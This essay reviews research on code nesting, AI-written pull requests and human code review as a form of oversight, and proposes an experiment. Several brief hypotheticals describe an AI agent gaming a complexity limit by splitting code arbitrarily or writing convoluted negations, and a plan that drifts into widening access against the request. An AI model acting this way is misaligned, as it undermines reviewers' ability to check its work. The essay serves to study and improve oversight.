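Agents that write whole changes by themselves might behave differently. They usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that people can review before merging it into the project. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) measured the deepest indentation in pull requests from five coding agents and from people between December 2024 and July 2025. The median was four levels for Claude Code and three for the other agents and for people.

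But the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, while the medians for the others were between 52 and 96. The deepest line in a large change tends to be deeper than the deepest line in a small one, even if the same programmer wrote both.

*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When agents restructured the same code repeatedly, its Cognitive Complexity dropped sharply after the first pass and then changed little. SonarSource, which sells code analysis, made the tool that produced these scores and built in its assumption that nesting makes code harder to understand. Still, the early drop suggests that a reviewer who gets convoluted code from an agent can often get a simpler version by asking once.

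There is no good evidence that AI systems nest more deeply than people do in code of the same length. But averages can't show how often AI systems write functions with four or more levels of nesting, which are the functions a depth limit would affect.

Some problems in AI-written code may have little to do with its structure. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, had agents rewrite functions from real projects. An agent then had to make a further change, starting from either the human version or the rewritten one. Success rates were usually lower with the rewritten version, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

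Patel and colleagues looked at the cases where an agent succeeded with only one of the two versions. Differences in Cognitive Complexity didn't help predict which version that was (odds ratio 1.00, where 1 means no relationship). It was more likely to be the human version when the rewrite had changed how the code checked its inputs or handled errors (odds ratio 1.83).

The access check could have this kind of problem. Suppose the human version reads `doc.locked`, which causes an error if a document has no such field. An agent might instead write `getattr(doc, "locked", None)`, which treats a missing field as "not locked", so the document opens. Both versions have the same nesting, and the agent's may even look more careful. Patel and colleagues didn't test whether people notice such changes, but a reviewer who concentrated on the most deeply nested lines could easily miss this one.

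### Knowing that an AI wrote it

Detection rates for AI-written code are scarce. The 86 Python programmers who judged a language model's assertions caught 49% of the incorrect ones. An assertion is usually a single line, so deep nesting probably wasn't the main reason they missed the rest. It's also unclear from that figure whether they missed errors because they trusted the AI or because the task was hard. To find out, researchers have to keep the code the same and change only what reviewers believe about its author.

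In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code. Randomly assigned labels described the author of each piece as junior or very senior, and as having used AI or not.

The AI label made no detectable difference to how reviewers rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they left. But reviewers rated the same code as lower in quality, less secure and less readable when they thought a junior engineer had written it, which is one more reason to be wary of readability ratings.

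Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, eight in total, but the researchers don't report how many of them reviewers found. The number of comments is a poor measure of bugs found, because a reviewer can leave three comments about variable names and miss the bug. Some reviewers left no comments on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began requiring at least one partway through the study.

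The result may also depend on the reviewers, 97.8% of whom used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues describe an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. Almost all of that difference came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. The Microsoft labels also described a person using AI as a tool, and people might react differently to code from an agent working alone. In another study that Butler and colleagues describe, engineers rejected patches more often when they were labeled as machine-written.

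Rejecting more code isn't the same as finding more faults, because distrust of machines may only lower a reviewer's threshold for reporting a problem.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but some parts were labelled with the name of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled code. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, didn't change.

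The label also quoted a prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt in their review. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from comparing the code with the prompt rather than from a reaction to AI as such. The researchers planted faults to make the task realistic and deliberately didn't score whether participants found them.

The increase of up to 60% was for the more complex code, which is the closest any of these experiments came to combining structure with authorship. According to Khojah and colleagues, Park and colleagues' eye-tracking study found that people also spent less time looking at code with less nesting. A deeply nested function with an AI label might therefore get the most attention, but it is unknown whether people would find more faults as a result.

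There is some evidence that knowing code is AI-written could change how people check it. In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, reported in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), developers checked and repaired AI-written code, but the researchers told only some of them where it came from. Those who knew searched more and did better, but also reported a higher workload.

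The experiment had only 28 developers, and they had to fix the code as well as find what was wrong with it. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), they also couldn't reliably recognise AI-written code by themselves. If knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the code makes reviewers more careful, they will get that benefit only when somebody tells them.

### Twice as many pull requests

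Extra care takes time, and AI systems can produce code much faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year.

The company reached its target. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and the median size of a pull request rose from 35 changed lines to 61. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

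For every 100 pull requests before the target there were therefore about 310 by April 2026. He and colleagues' percentages imply that people dealt with them roughly like this:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 145 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but they didn't keep up with the growing total. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, although AI tools were reviewing 84% of all pull requests by the end.

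There were twice as many pull requests per reviewer, and each was about 1.7 times as long, so a reviewer who read every changed line would have had about three and a half times as much to read. In Ajami and colleagues' experiment, people took about 17% less time on the shallower set of ifs. A saving of that size would offset only a small part of the increase.

Reviewers did scrutinise AI-written code. Pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to being merged.

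### Why a steady revert rate proves little

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, which undo changes already merged, fell slightly. He and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show that review caught the faults.

Let f be the share of submitted changes that are faulty, h the share of those that review stops, and q the share of the remaining faulty changes that somebody later reverts. Ignoring changes that people revert for other reasons, reverts as a share of submitted changes are

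r = f × (1 − h) × q

Here are three invented cases with the same result:

| | Faulty (f) | Stopped by review (h) | Later reverted (q) | Revert rate (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original situation | 10% | 60% | 25% | 1% |
| Review gets worse, authors make fewer mistakes | 6.7% | 40% | 25% | 1% |
| Review gets worse, people revert fewer of the missed faults | 10% | 40% | 16.7% | 1% |

The second case could happen if the AI writes better code than the people it replaces. The third could happen if nobody understands the new code well enough to notice that it is wrong, or if programmers fix faults with another change instead of reverting. In the third case, the share of changes that are faulty and get past review rises from 4% to 6%, but the revert rate does not reflect this increase.

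He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests of all kinds. This may be a sign of repairs, but they can't tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, which is evidence against there being many obvious new faults.

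Revert rates also depend on the work people give an agent. Kraishan found that 6.1% of merged pull requests from OpenAI's Codex were reverted within 90 days, compared with 14.5% of those from the agent Devin and 11.5% of those from people. Codex may write more reliable code, or its users may give it safer tasks. The revert rates don't show which explanation is right or how many faults reviewers missed in any of the three groups.

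### Who counts as a reviewer

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in public projects received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that did occur. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests by people working with AI were closed without any explicit review.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of the merged pull requests from agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to the figure for human authors, about 14%.

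Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if researchers count the person who gave the agent its task as an independent reviewer, and less if they count that person as an author checking their own work. That person was the only one to examine 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones.

For finding faults, the answer is probably in between. The person who wrote the request didn't write the code, so they can look at it fairly fresh, and they know what they wanted. But if the request itself was wrong, they will probably struggle to notice. Someone who forgot to mention locked documents when asking for an access check may well forget them again when reviewing the code.

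The averages also hide large differences between contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in AI research projects, the review rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower than for others. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

### What reviewers complain about

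Agarwal and colleagues mainly studied what programmers think is happening to code review. They sampled 3,100 articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label the claims in them, and then worked out by hand how the claims were related. Reviewers complain about the volume of code, fatigue, polished code whose faults are hard to see, and not knowing what the code was supposed to achieve.

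These are opinions, and people with strong views or a product to sell are more likely to publish theirs. The researchers also warn that AI may have written some of the posts. Even so, the complaints are useful for deciding what to measure.

If polish already makes AI-written code look more trustworthy than it is, flattening the code to help reviewers could add to the problem. In the experiment by Johnson, Lubo and colleagues, less nesting made people more confident but barely improved their judgments.

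Not knowing the purpose of the code is a more basic obstacle, because reviewers then can't see which conditions are missing, however the code is nested. Participants who used the prompt in Khojah and colleagues' experiment had found a partial solution.

Fatigue is harder to attribute to AI. In *Beyond Productivity*, Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues (2026) had 21 developers at the software company SAP rate their mental load over four days. The ratings were related to both the kind of task and whether the developers used AI, so a company that wants less tired reviewers may also need to look at the rest of their work.

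### Checking an agent's plan

Many agents can show a plan for approval before they act. None of the studies above had people check such a plan, so none tested whether the number of levels in it matters. Such experiments may exist, but for now any conclusion about plans has to be drawn from studies of code and process models, and approving a plan differs from both in ways that could affect the results.

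A plan describes work that hasn't happened yet, so the reviewer has less evidence to judge it by. A programmer who doubts the access check can run it with a locked document, but someone who doubts the step "copy the access rules" can only ask the agent to explain it or wait to see what the agent does.

The plan should also serve the original request, and each level of nesting adds a step between the two. Suppose a manager asks an agent to move the company's documents and keep everyone's access the same. The agent adds the task "simplify permissions before the move", under that "merge similar groups", and under that "give each merged group the widest access any member has". Each step is a plausible way to carry out the one above it, but the last one breaks the original request. To catch this, the reviewer has to compare the last step with the manager's request, not just with the task above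 it.

Deeper plans could therefore contain more faults even if reviewers are just as good at finding each one. If each link has a 95% chance of staying true to the request, and mistakes are independent, all the links hold 86% of the time in a three-link plan and 74% of the time in a six-link plan. Real plans won't follow this arithmetic exactly. A study that found more missed faults in deep plans would have to check whether reviewers caught a smaller share of the faults or the plans contained more of them.

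Approval rates wouldn't answer the question either. If people approve 95% of an agent's plans, the plans may be good or the reviewers may be inattentive. Counting people's edits has a similar problem, because many edits express a preference instead of correcting a fault. Duma and colleagues found that when people took part in reviews of AI-written code, they were often steering the agent instead of evaluating the code separately, and editing a plan is steering almost by definition. Measuring oversight requires giving reviewers a mix of sound plans and plans with known faults.

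### The untested steps

None of the studies discussed so far varies both nesting depth and AI authorship and counts the faults that people find.

Deep nesting therefore weakens oversight of AI only if AI systems make the kinds of mistakes that nesting hides. A misplaced `else` is probably one, since it involves several levels at once. A default value that masks an error fits on one line, so nesting is less likely to hide it. If most faults in AI-written code are like the default value, depth will matter less than it does in human code, even though the two are nested about equally.

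They also have to assume something about how reviewers behave under time pressure, which could strengthen or weaken the effect of nesting. Nested code takes longer to read, so reviewers in a hurry may make mistakes they would have avoided with more time. But a reviewer who approves a change without reading it will miss its faults however deeply the code is nested.

At the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewed 68% of the pull requests. Suppose flattening the code raised the share of faults a person catches by 10 percentage points, and faults were spread evenly across pull requests. The overall gain would then be at most 6.8 points, or 2.1 points if only the reviewers who wrote comments had really read the code.

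## How expertise and tools change the effect

Flattening code should help beginners more than experienced reviewers. Someone who has written hundreds of access checks may take in four nested conditions at a glance, while a beginner has to work through each one. Tools can also do some of the work that nesting creates, but they usually give the reviewer other work.

### Seeing four conditions as one

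People can combine several items in working memory into one, which psychologists call chunking. Someone who knows the word "lock" remembers one word, not four letters. Similarly, an experienced programmer can read the flat access check as "turn away anyone who isn't allowed in" instead of holding the four conditions separately.

If programmers chunk code in this way, nesting should cause them little difficulty when the pattern is familiar. Unusual code should remove this advantage, or even turn it into a weakness. For example, if one `else` in a nested access check lets people in instead of refusing them, a beginner who reads every line might notice, but an expert who has already recognised "an access check" might not read that line closely.

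Much of the advantage of experience seems to come from recognising meaningful names. In the eye-tracking experiment reported in *What Drives the Reading Order of Programmers?*, Peitek, Siegmund and Apel compared 12 novices with 19 more experienced programmers on short Java programs. When the names in the code were meaningful, the experienced group took 55 seconds on average and the novices 76. When the researchers replaced the names with meaningless strings, the averages were 90 and 97 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance.

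Three of the programs with meaningless names also contained an unintended mistake, a name that the program never defined. Novices noticed it in 7 of 11 cases and experienced programmers in 2 of 7, but the numbers are very small and the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.079). One experienced programmer said that they recognised the object from its name without checking every character. Others were used to editors that underline such errors, so they didn't look for them.

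### Experience usually helps

Ajami and colleagues found little effect of experience in their online game. Programmers with at least five years' experience took about 15% less time to answer correctly, but this wasn't quite significant (p = 0.058). Sex, having a degree and self-rated skill made no significant difference either.

Age was the only significant factor, and people aged 30 or over took about 16% longer (p = 0.024). But older programmers also tended to have more experience, and the effect of age was no longer significant when the researchers left experience out of the model. They suspect the slow group was people over 30 who were new to programming.

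After allowing for all these factors, times varied about twice as much between types of code as between people, so the type of code may affect speed more than the reader does. But the experiment wasn't designed to test expertise, and the researchers point out that the task may have been too easy to separate good programmers from average ones.

In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?* (2013), Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine asked 162 people to predict the output of ten small Python programs, some of which broke the reader's expectations. Each additional year of Python experience raised the odds of a perfect answer by about 9%.

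In one program, though, experience seemed to cause a mistake. The program filtered two lists of numbers, printed the filtered lists, and then printed the numbers that the two *original* lists had in common. In 22% of answers, people gave the numbers that the *filtered* lists had in common. One participant explained that this seemed like the logical next step. The odds of making this mistake rose by 44% with each year of Python experience. The paper reports "p < 0.5", presumably a misprint for 0.05, and this was one of many comparisons, so the result needs replication.

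A simpler program from the same experiment is about nesting itself:

```
for i in [1, 2, 3, 4]:
    print("The count is", i)

    print("Done counting")
```

The last line is inside the loop, so it runs four times. With the two blank lines, 59% of answers treated it as though it came after the loop, compared with 15% without them. Both versions had the same single level of indentation. The words "Done counting" probably made the mistake more likely. Hansen and colleagues found no significant effect of experience on this error, so an expert reviewer may be no less likely than a beginner to make it.

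### Memory matters for some faults

None of those participants was reviewing code for faults. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, nearly all professionals, review one small and two large changes to a text editor. The changes contained 22 faults, most of which the researchers had planted. Afterwards, 45 of the reviewers took a memory test that involved remembering letters while doing sums.

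The researchers classified six of the faults as "delocalized", meaning that reviewers had to combine information from several parts of the code to find them. For example, a reviewer has to compare a call with the function's definition to notice that the call passes its arguments in the wrong order. The other faults, such as an off-by-one condition, were visible in one place.

People with better memories found more of the delocalized faults (τ = 0.24, p = 0.019), but not more of the others (τ = −0.01). Ignoring ties, a Kendall's τ of 0.24 means that in about 62% of pairs of people, the person with the better memory also found more delocalized faults.

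This is the best evidence so far that memory affects fault detection, and it fits the memory explanation of nesting. A misplaced `else` is like a delocalized fault, and a wrong operator is like a local one. But the delocalized faults were spread across different places in a change, not different levels of nesting, and a correlation can't show that memory caused the difference.

Memory mattered less than some other factors. Reviewers who spent longer found more faults. Based on the researchers' models, finding one more fault of any kind took about 15 more minutes, and finding one more delocalized fault took about 47. People who reviewed code often also found more delocalized faults (τ = 0.31), while years of Java experience had almost no correlation with finding them (τ = 0.07). Practice at reviewing may therefore help more than practice at programming, although these are only two of many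 correlations in the data.

The size of the change had a large effect. Reviewers found 59% of the faults in the small change and 35% in the large ones. The small and large changes contained different faults, so the researchers also compared swapped arguments, a type that appeared in both. Reviewers found this type 76% of the time in the small change, but they found one such fault only 36% of the time in the comparable large change when it came next.

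Baum and colleagues found no significant sign that the large changes hurt reviewers with poor memories more than others, as we would expect if the changes had overloaded memory. Reviewers may instead have read faster or lost patience. Either way, splitting up a large change could help reviewers more than reducing its nesting.

### Tools that rewrite the code

Programmers have several ways to get rid of deep nesting or hide it, and many tools can do it for them. Each makes one job easier for the reader and adds another:

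| Change | What the reader can stop doing | What the reader has to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Early returns | Matching each `else` with its `if` | Checking for exits above each line |
| Extracted functions | Reading every detail in one place | Jumping to each function, or trusting its name |
| Folded blocks | Looking past irrelevant lines | Deciding which blocks to open |
| Complexity limits | Working through the most convoluted functions | Following code that the author split up to meet the limit |

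A guard clause is an early return at the top of a function. According to *Spreadsheet Refactoring* (2010), which applies programmers' advice to spreadsheets, an `if` with an `else` suggests to readers that both cases are equally likely and important. A guard clause instead marks a case as rare, handles it and returns. This should help reviewers see the function's main purpose.

*Right and wrong* (2022), an essay on the design of programming languages, makes the case against early returns. If a function has only one exit, at the end, the reader knows that the code always runs to the end and doesn't have to look for ways out. The essay concedes that science hasn't established the benefits of this rule, but it is easy to see the problem it is meant to prevent:

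```
def may_open(user, doc):
    if not user.signed_in:
        return False
    if doc.locked:
        return False
    record_attempt(user, doc)
    return True
```

The line that records attempts isn't inside any `if`, so its nesting depth is zero. But it runs only when the function is about to let someone in, so the log leaves out refused attempts, which a security team would most want to know about. A reviewer who judged the line by its indentation would miss this.

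### Jumping between functions

Extracting a function means moving some code into a function of its own and calling it by name. The access check could become:

```
def may_open(user, doc):
    return valid_user(user) and can_use(user, doc)

def valid_user(user):
    return user.signed_in and user.active

def can_use(user, doc):
    return user.team == doc.team and not doc.locked
```

No `if`s remain and each function is short, but a reader has to visit three places to see all four conditions. Peitek and colleagues measure this by adding up the distances in lines between each call and the function it calls, then dividing by the average function length. The distances here are 2 and 5 lines and the average length is 2, so the score is 3.5, compared with 0 for the flat access check.

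In one experiment, people's eyes moved up and down more when a program had a high score, but this didn't obviously make them less accurate. With meaningful names, all 20 people who read the highest-scoring program (a score of 20) worked out its output correctly. Only 5 of 21 did so for a sorting program with a score of about 3. The programs had at most 30 lines, and jumps between functions might do more harm when the functions are in different files.

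Direct comparisons of code with and without extracted functions have had mixed results. *Refactoring for Novices in Java* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 beginners and found that extraction cut the time they spent looking at the relevant code by 70% to 79% in two tasks. But it also reports that extraction can make code harder for beginners to understand, and that meaningful function names didn't always help.

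Hansen and colleagues tested two versions of the program with the two lists. People averaged 4.7 out of 10 on the version with extracted functions and 5.8 on the version without them, but the researchers report no significant effect.

The bigger danger for a reviewer is a function with a misleading name. Another of Hansen and colleagues' programs called functions named `add_1` and `twice` on a number, but because of how Python works, neither changed it. About half the participants got the answer wrong, apparently because they assumed the functions did what their names implied. If `valid_user` forgot to check whether the account is active, a reviewer could read `may_open`, find it clear and approve it.

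The experiment on file order suggests that moving the function to a file further down the review could make this worse. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) notes that files further down also get fewer comments.

### Folding and complexity limits

Most code editors can fold a block into a single line. Folding works much like collapsing a sub-process in a process model, so it should have the same advantages and drawbacks.

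Some editors keep the lines that open the enclosing blocks at the top of the screen as the reader scrolls down. This is more promising for nested code because readers don't have to remember the outer conditions and nothing is hidden, though it takes up a few lines of screen space. If the memory explanation is right, it should help more as the nesting gets deeper.

Complexity limits act before the reviewer sees the code. A tool scores each function and warns the author, or blocks the change, if the score is too high. SonarSource's limit of 15 applies to a function's total Cognitive Complexity, not its nesting depth, so five `if`s nested inside one another score exactly 15 and pass, while sixteen in a row fail.

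The limit also applies to each function separately, so the author can always get under it by splitting the code. The three functions in the extracted access check each score only 1. Some splits make code clearer, but an AI agent that has to lower a score could cut a function at an arbitrary point and give the pieces vague names. The reviewer would then have to jump between the pieces to follow code that isn't much clearer.

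*To What Extent Cognitive-Driven Development Improves Code Readability?* (2022) collected developers' opinions on code rewritten to reduce its complexity. One rewrite merged four `if`s, three of them nested, into a single condition. Some developers complained that the nested version was hard to follow or indented too much. But when another rewrite moved a simple `if` into a separate method, one developer thought the change was unnecessary. These are only preferences, but they suggest that a tool should leave easy conditions alone.

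### Checklists and reading strategies

A checklist shows the reviewer what to look for without changing the code. It can reduce the load on memory, because the reviewer doesn't have to remember what to check or what they have already checked. It also takes time and gives the reviewer more to read.

In one experiment, 70 developers at an outsourcing company in India reviewed one small and two large code changes. Most of the developers rarely reviewed code. Some worked in their own way, some used a checklist, and some used a checklist with step-by-step guidance.

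Participants found few defects whichever method they used, averaging 12.5% of those in the small change and 7.5% and 2.4% of those in the large ones. These were too few for the experiment to show much about the checklists.

On the hardest change, reviewers with the plain checklist reported lower cognitive load and found more defects per hour than those without a checklist. The guided checklist was associated with better results on the small change, but this association disappeared after the researchers adjusted for cognitive load and factors such as stress and review time. On one of the large changes, the guided checklist was associated with slightly worse results. It also added about half an hour to the session.

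Surprisingly, people who reported a higher cognitive load found more defects in the small change. The researchers suggest that reviewers have to put in mental effort to find defects. If so, a tool that makes reviewing feel easier could lead people to try less hard and find fewer of them.

Reading order may matter too. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes two eye-tracking studies in which reviewers who spent longer scanning the whole code at the start found defects sooner. In nested code, a first scan would show readers where each block begins and ends before they get into the details. But good reviewers may simply be more likely to scan first, so telling everyone to do it might not help.

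A checklist could target nesting directly by having the reviewer write the matching condition next to each `else`, or list everything that must be true before a script deletes a file. It could also include the company's rule, which would help with missing conditions at any depth. The experiment with the Indian developers didn't test items like these on code of different depths.

### Asking an AI to explain the code

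An AI assistant can turn nested conditions into a sentence such as "active team members can open unlocked documents". This leaves the reader with less to work out, but they have to write a prompt, read the answer and decide whether to believe it.

*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) measured this extra work. Twenty computer science students read six pieces of Java code, each about 30 to 70 lines long. For half of the pieces, they could ask Google's Gemini about the code. They then answered four questions about each piece without the AI, though they could still see the code.

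Throughout, a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder buzzed every few seconds, and the student had to press a button in response. People respond more slowly when their main task takes up more of their attention, so the delay measures mental load. Reaction times were 11.2% longer with AI assistance. The researchers left out the periods when students were typing, so typing doesn't explain the difference.

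The students' own ratings of workload and difficulty didn't change significantly. But they reacted 6.9% more slowly during the questions, when the AI was no longer available. White and colleagues think the students had built a weaker understanding of the code and had to make up for it later. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

Students understood the code almost equally well with and without the AI, averaging 3.22 correct answers out of 4 with it and 3.23 without. They got all four questions right on at least half of the tasks, so the AI had little room to improve their scores. About a quarter of the students described relying on the AI's explanation instead of reading the code. One said they had missed a lot of important information as a result.

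The experiment can't show whether AI assistance helps people catch faults, because the students only had to understand what the code did. The extra load might even have been useful if it came from comparing the explanation with the code. The researchers also didn't vary nesting depth, so the AI may be more helpful with deeply nested code than with the code they used.

### Letting an AI review the code

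An AI system can also review the code. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, ran a team of AI agents on 465 pull requests that other agents had written. Four agents reviewed each pull request, and a fifth fixed the problems they reported. The researchers registered their main analysis before running it and repeated the process with three language models.

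One study examined whether bad code is more expensive to review, using CodeHealth, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file has problems such as deeply nested conditionals, complex methods or duplicated logic. Each additional point was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. At that rate, a typical healthy pull request would use about 22% to 35% fewer tokens than a typical unhealthy one with the same number of changed lines.

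The AI reviewers seem to have needed more tokens for unhealthy files mainly because those files were longer, as in the rival explanation for people, so the difference should not be attributed to nesting. The typical unhealthy file had 2,146 lines and the typical healthy one 128, and when the researchers allowed for file size, the link between CodeHealth and token use was no longer significant. One of the researchers works for CodeScene, which sells the score, but the paper openly reports this inconvenient result.

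The number of comments the AI reviewers wrote was unrelated to CodeHealth, but it rose with the number of separate problems CodeScene's tool counted in the files. Files with twice as many problems received 10% to 19% more comments, after the researchers controlled for file size.

The agents could make a steady number of comments without being equally good at reviewing healthy and unhealthy code. If a healthy pull request has 4 faults, an unhealthy one has 8, and the agents correctly report 4 in each, they have caught every fault in the first but only half in the second. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues didn't have a list of the real faults, so they couldn't calculate a hit rate. No people took part in the reviews, so the result doesn't show whether a human would catch more faults in healthier code or with help from the agents' comments.

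*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* reports an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed programs, sometimes starting from a review written by a language model. With the AI's review, they found more of the minor issues but no more of the serious ones. They didn't save any time and weren't more confident in their reviews.

Reviewers with AI comments also tended to look where the comments pointed instead of searching the rest of the code. This could help if the AI is good at finding misplaced `else` branches and other faults that people miss in nested code. But if it misses the same faults, its comments will draw reviewers' attention away from those faults.

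Developers may still prefer to start from an AI's review, even though doing so led the 29 professionals to search less of the code for themselves. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at WirelessCar in Sweden, found that developers generally preferred this to asking the AI questions as they went along, though it depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

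## What the findings predict for oversight, and an experiment that would test it

If people stay accurate on nested code by reading it more slowly, nesting should make an overseer miss few extra faults when there is plenty of time and more when there isn't. This is an inference from experiments on reading code, not reviewing it, but their results allow a rough estimate of how much a shortage of time might matter.

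### One hour of reviewing

In Ajami and colleagues' experiment, participants took an average of 17.5 seconds to read a flat snippet and 21.1 seconds to read a nested one. At those speeds, a reviewer with one hour would get through about 206 flat snippets or 171 nested ones, which is 17% fewer. The error rates were 11.9% for flat snippets and 18.6% for nested ones, so the reviewer would misread about 12 of every 100 flat snippets and 19 of every 100 nested ones.

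Seven extra misreadings don't mean seven extra missed faults. The snippet has to contain a fault, the misreading has to hide it, and the reviewer has to be someone who would have recognised the fault after reading the code correctly. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the faults in code they read correctly and 10% of those in code they misread. These two figures are invented. If c is the share of the code they get to and m the share of that code they misread, the share of faults they catch is

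c × [0.6 × (1 − m) + 0.1 × m]

For a pile of snippets that would take exactly an hour to read if it were flat, this gives:

| | Code reached | Misread | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, one hour | 100% | 11.9% | 54% |
| Nested, no time limit | 100% | 18.6% | 51% |
| Nested, one hour | 83% | 18.6% | 42% |

Most of the loss comes from code that the reviewer never reaches. For the snippets written with if statements, which had nearly equal error rates, almost all of the loss comes from this unreached code.

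Reviewers might hurry instead of leaving code unread. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) describes two experiments, one on reviewing requirements and one on manual testing. In both, people under time pressure found fewer defects in total but more per minute, although the drop in the total was significant only for testing. So a reviewer who skims all the code might miss fewer defects than the table suggests.

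Skimming may work worse on nested code, though. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) proposes testing the hypothesis that time pressure adds more errors to complex tasks than to simple ones.

### Which faults should be harder to find

Nesting should do more to hide faults that span several levels than faults on a single line. This too is an inference, mainly from Baum and colleagues' finding that people with better memories found more of the faults spread across the code. If it is right, a reviewer with ten minutes for a deeply nested function should use the time to work out what must be true before each dangerous line runs, rather than proofread line by line.

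Folding should help only when the fault is inside one part and the reviewer opens that part. This is again an inference from the experiments on process models. Suppose folding raises the share of faults caught by 5 percentage points for faults inside one part and lowers it by 20 points for conflicts between parts. Folding would then help overall only if more than 80% of the faults were inside one part.

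### Advice and what it costs

An overseer who accepts the memory explanation should ask for early returns, or use an editor that keeps the enclosing conditions on the screen. A drawback of early returns is that they often reverse a condition, for example by changing `if user.signed_in` to `if not user.signed_in`.

Ajami and colleagues tested three ways of using "not" in a condition that checked three ranges. People got 8.2% wrong without negation, and 16.2%, 18.2% and 35.5% with the three negated forms. Only the last difference met the researchers' stricter threshold for significance. These were long conditions, so a single `not` in an early return probably causes far fewer errors.

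The form with 35.5% errors put one "not" in front of a whole list of alternatives. An AI agent told to lower a complexity score could easily write the access check that way:

```
return not (not user.signed_in or not user.active
            or user.team != doc.team or doc.locked)
```

This version has a Cognitive Complexity of 1, compared with 10 for the nested ifs and 4 for the early returns. It gives the same answers without any ifs, but few reviewers would find it easier to read. An overseer should therefore ask for short, plain conditions instead of a lower score. Any rewriting should happen before the review, since it can introduce new faults.

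If the rival explanation is right, the overseer should ask for shorter functions, though the reader may then have to jump between them. Shorter functions may not help professionals much. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments*, found six studies in which program length affected comprehension and seven in which it didn't. Every study that tested only experts was one of those seven.

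Someone who thinks hierarchy helps should keep the levels, require accurate names for the parts, and hide whatever a given check doesn't need. They will also need a second pass to look for conflicts between parts.

Giving reviewers more time makes sense on any of these views, and it has more direct evidence. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Review speed affected the share of defects the developers removed, even after allowing for differences in ability. Kemerer and Paulk recommend reading at most 200 lines an hour, a pace at which reviews caught more than half of the defects in the code.

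At that pace, a reviewer would need 18 minutes for a 61-line pull request, the median size by April 2026 at the company He and colleagues studied. Many reviewers don't have that much time, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) names shipping deadlines and long review queues as barriers to careful review.

A limit counted in lines also allows less time for the nested access check (about two minutes for seven lines) than for the flat one (three minutes for ten), although both contain the same four conditions.

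### Designing the test

An experiment could settle much of this by giving professional reviewers short functions to check, some faulty and some correct. It should vary the nesting depth, the location of the fault, the stated author and the time available, while keeping the functions' length and number of conditions the same.

Take a rule that lets people open a document if they have signed in, nobody has suspended them, they belong to the document's team, and they last visited within 30 days:

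```
# nested
if user.signed_in:
    idle = hours_since(user.last_visit)
    if not user.suspended:
        if user.team == doc.team:
            if idle <= 30:
                return True
return False

# flat
if not user.signed_in: return False
idle = hours_since(user.last_visit)
if user.suspended: return False
if user.team != doc.team: return False
if idle > 30: return False
return True
```

Both versions contain the same fault. The rule allows 30 days, but the code counts hours. Neither the line that calculates `idle` nor the line that tests it is wrong by itself, so the reviewer has to connect the two. To create a fault on a single line instead, the researchers could count days correctly and reverse the team check.

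Writing each early return on one line keeps the lengths almost equal, at seven and six lines. Ajami and colleagues considered padding their shorter snippets with meaningless lines, but decided that readers would waste effort wondering what the lines were for.

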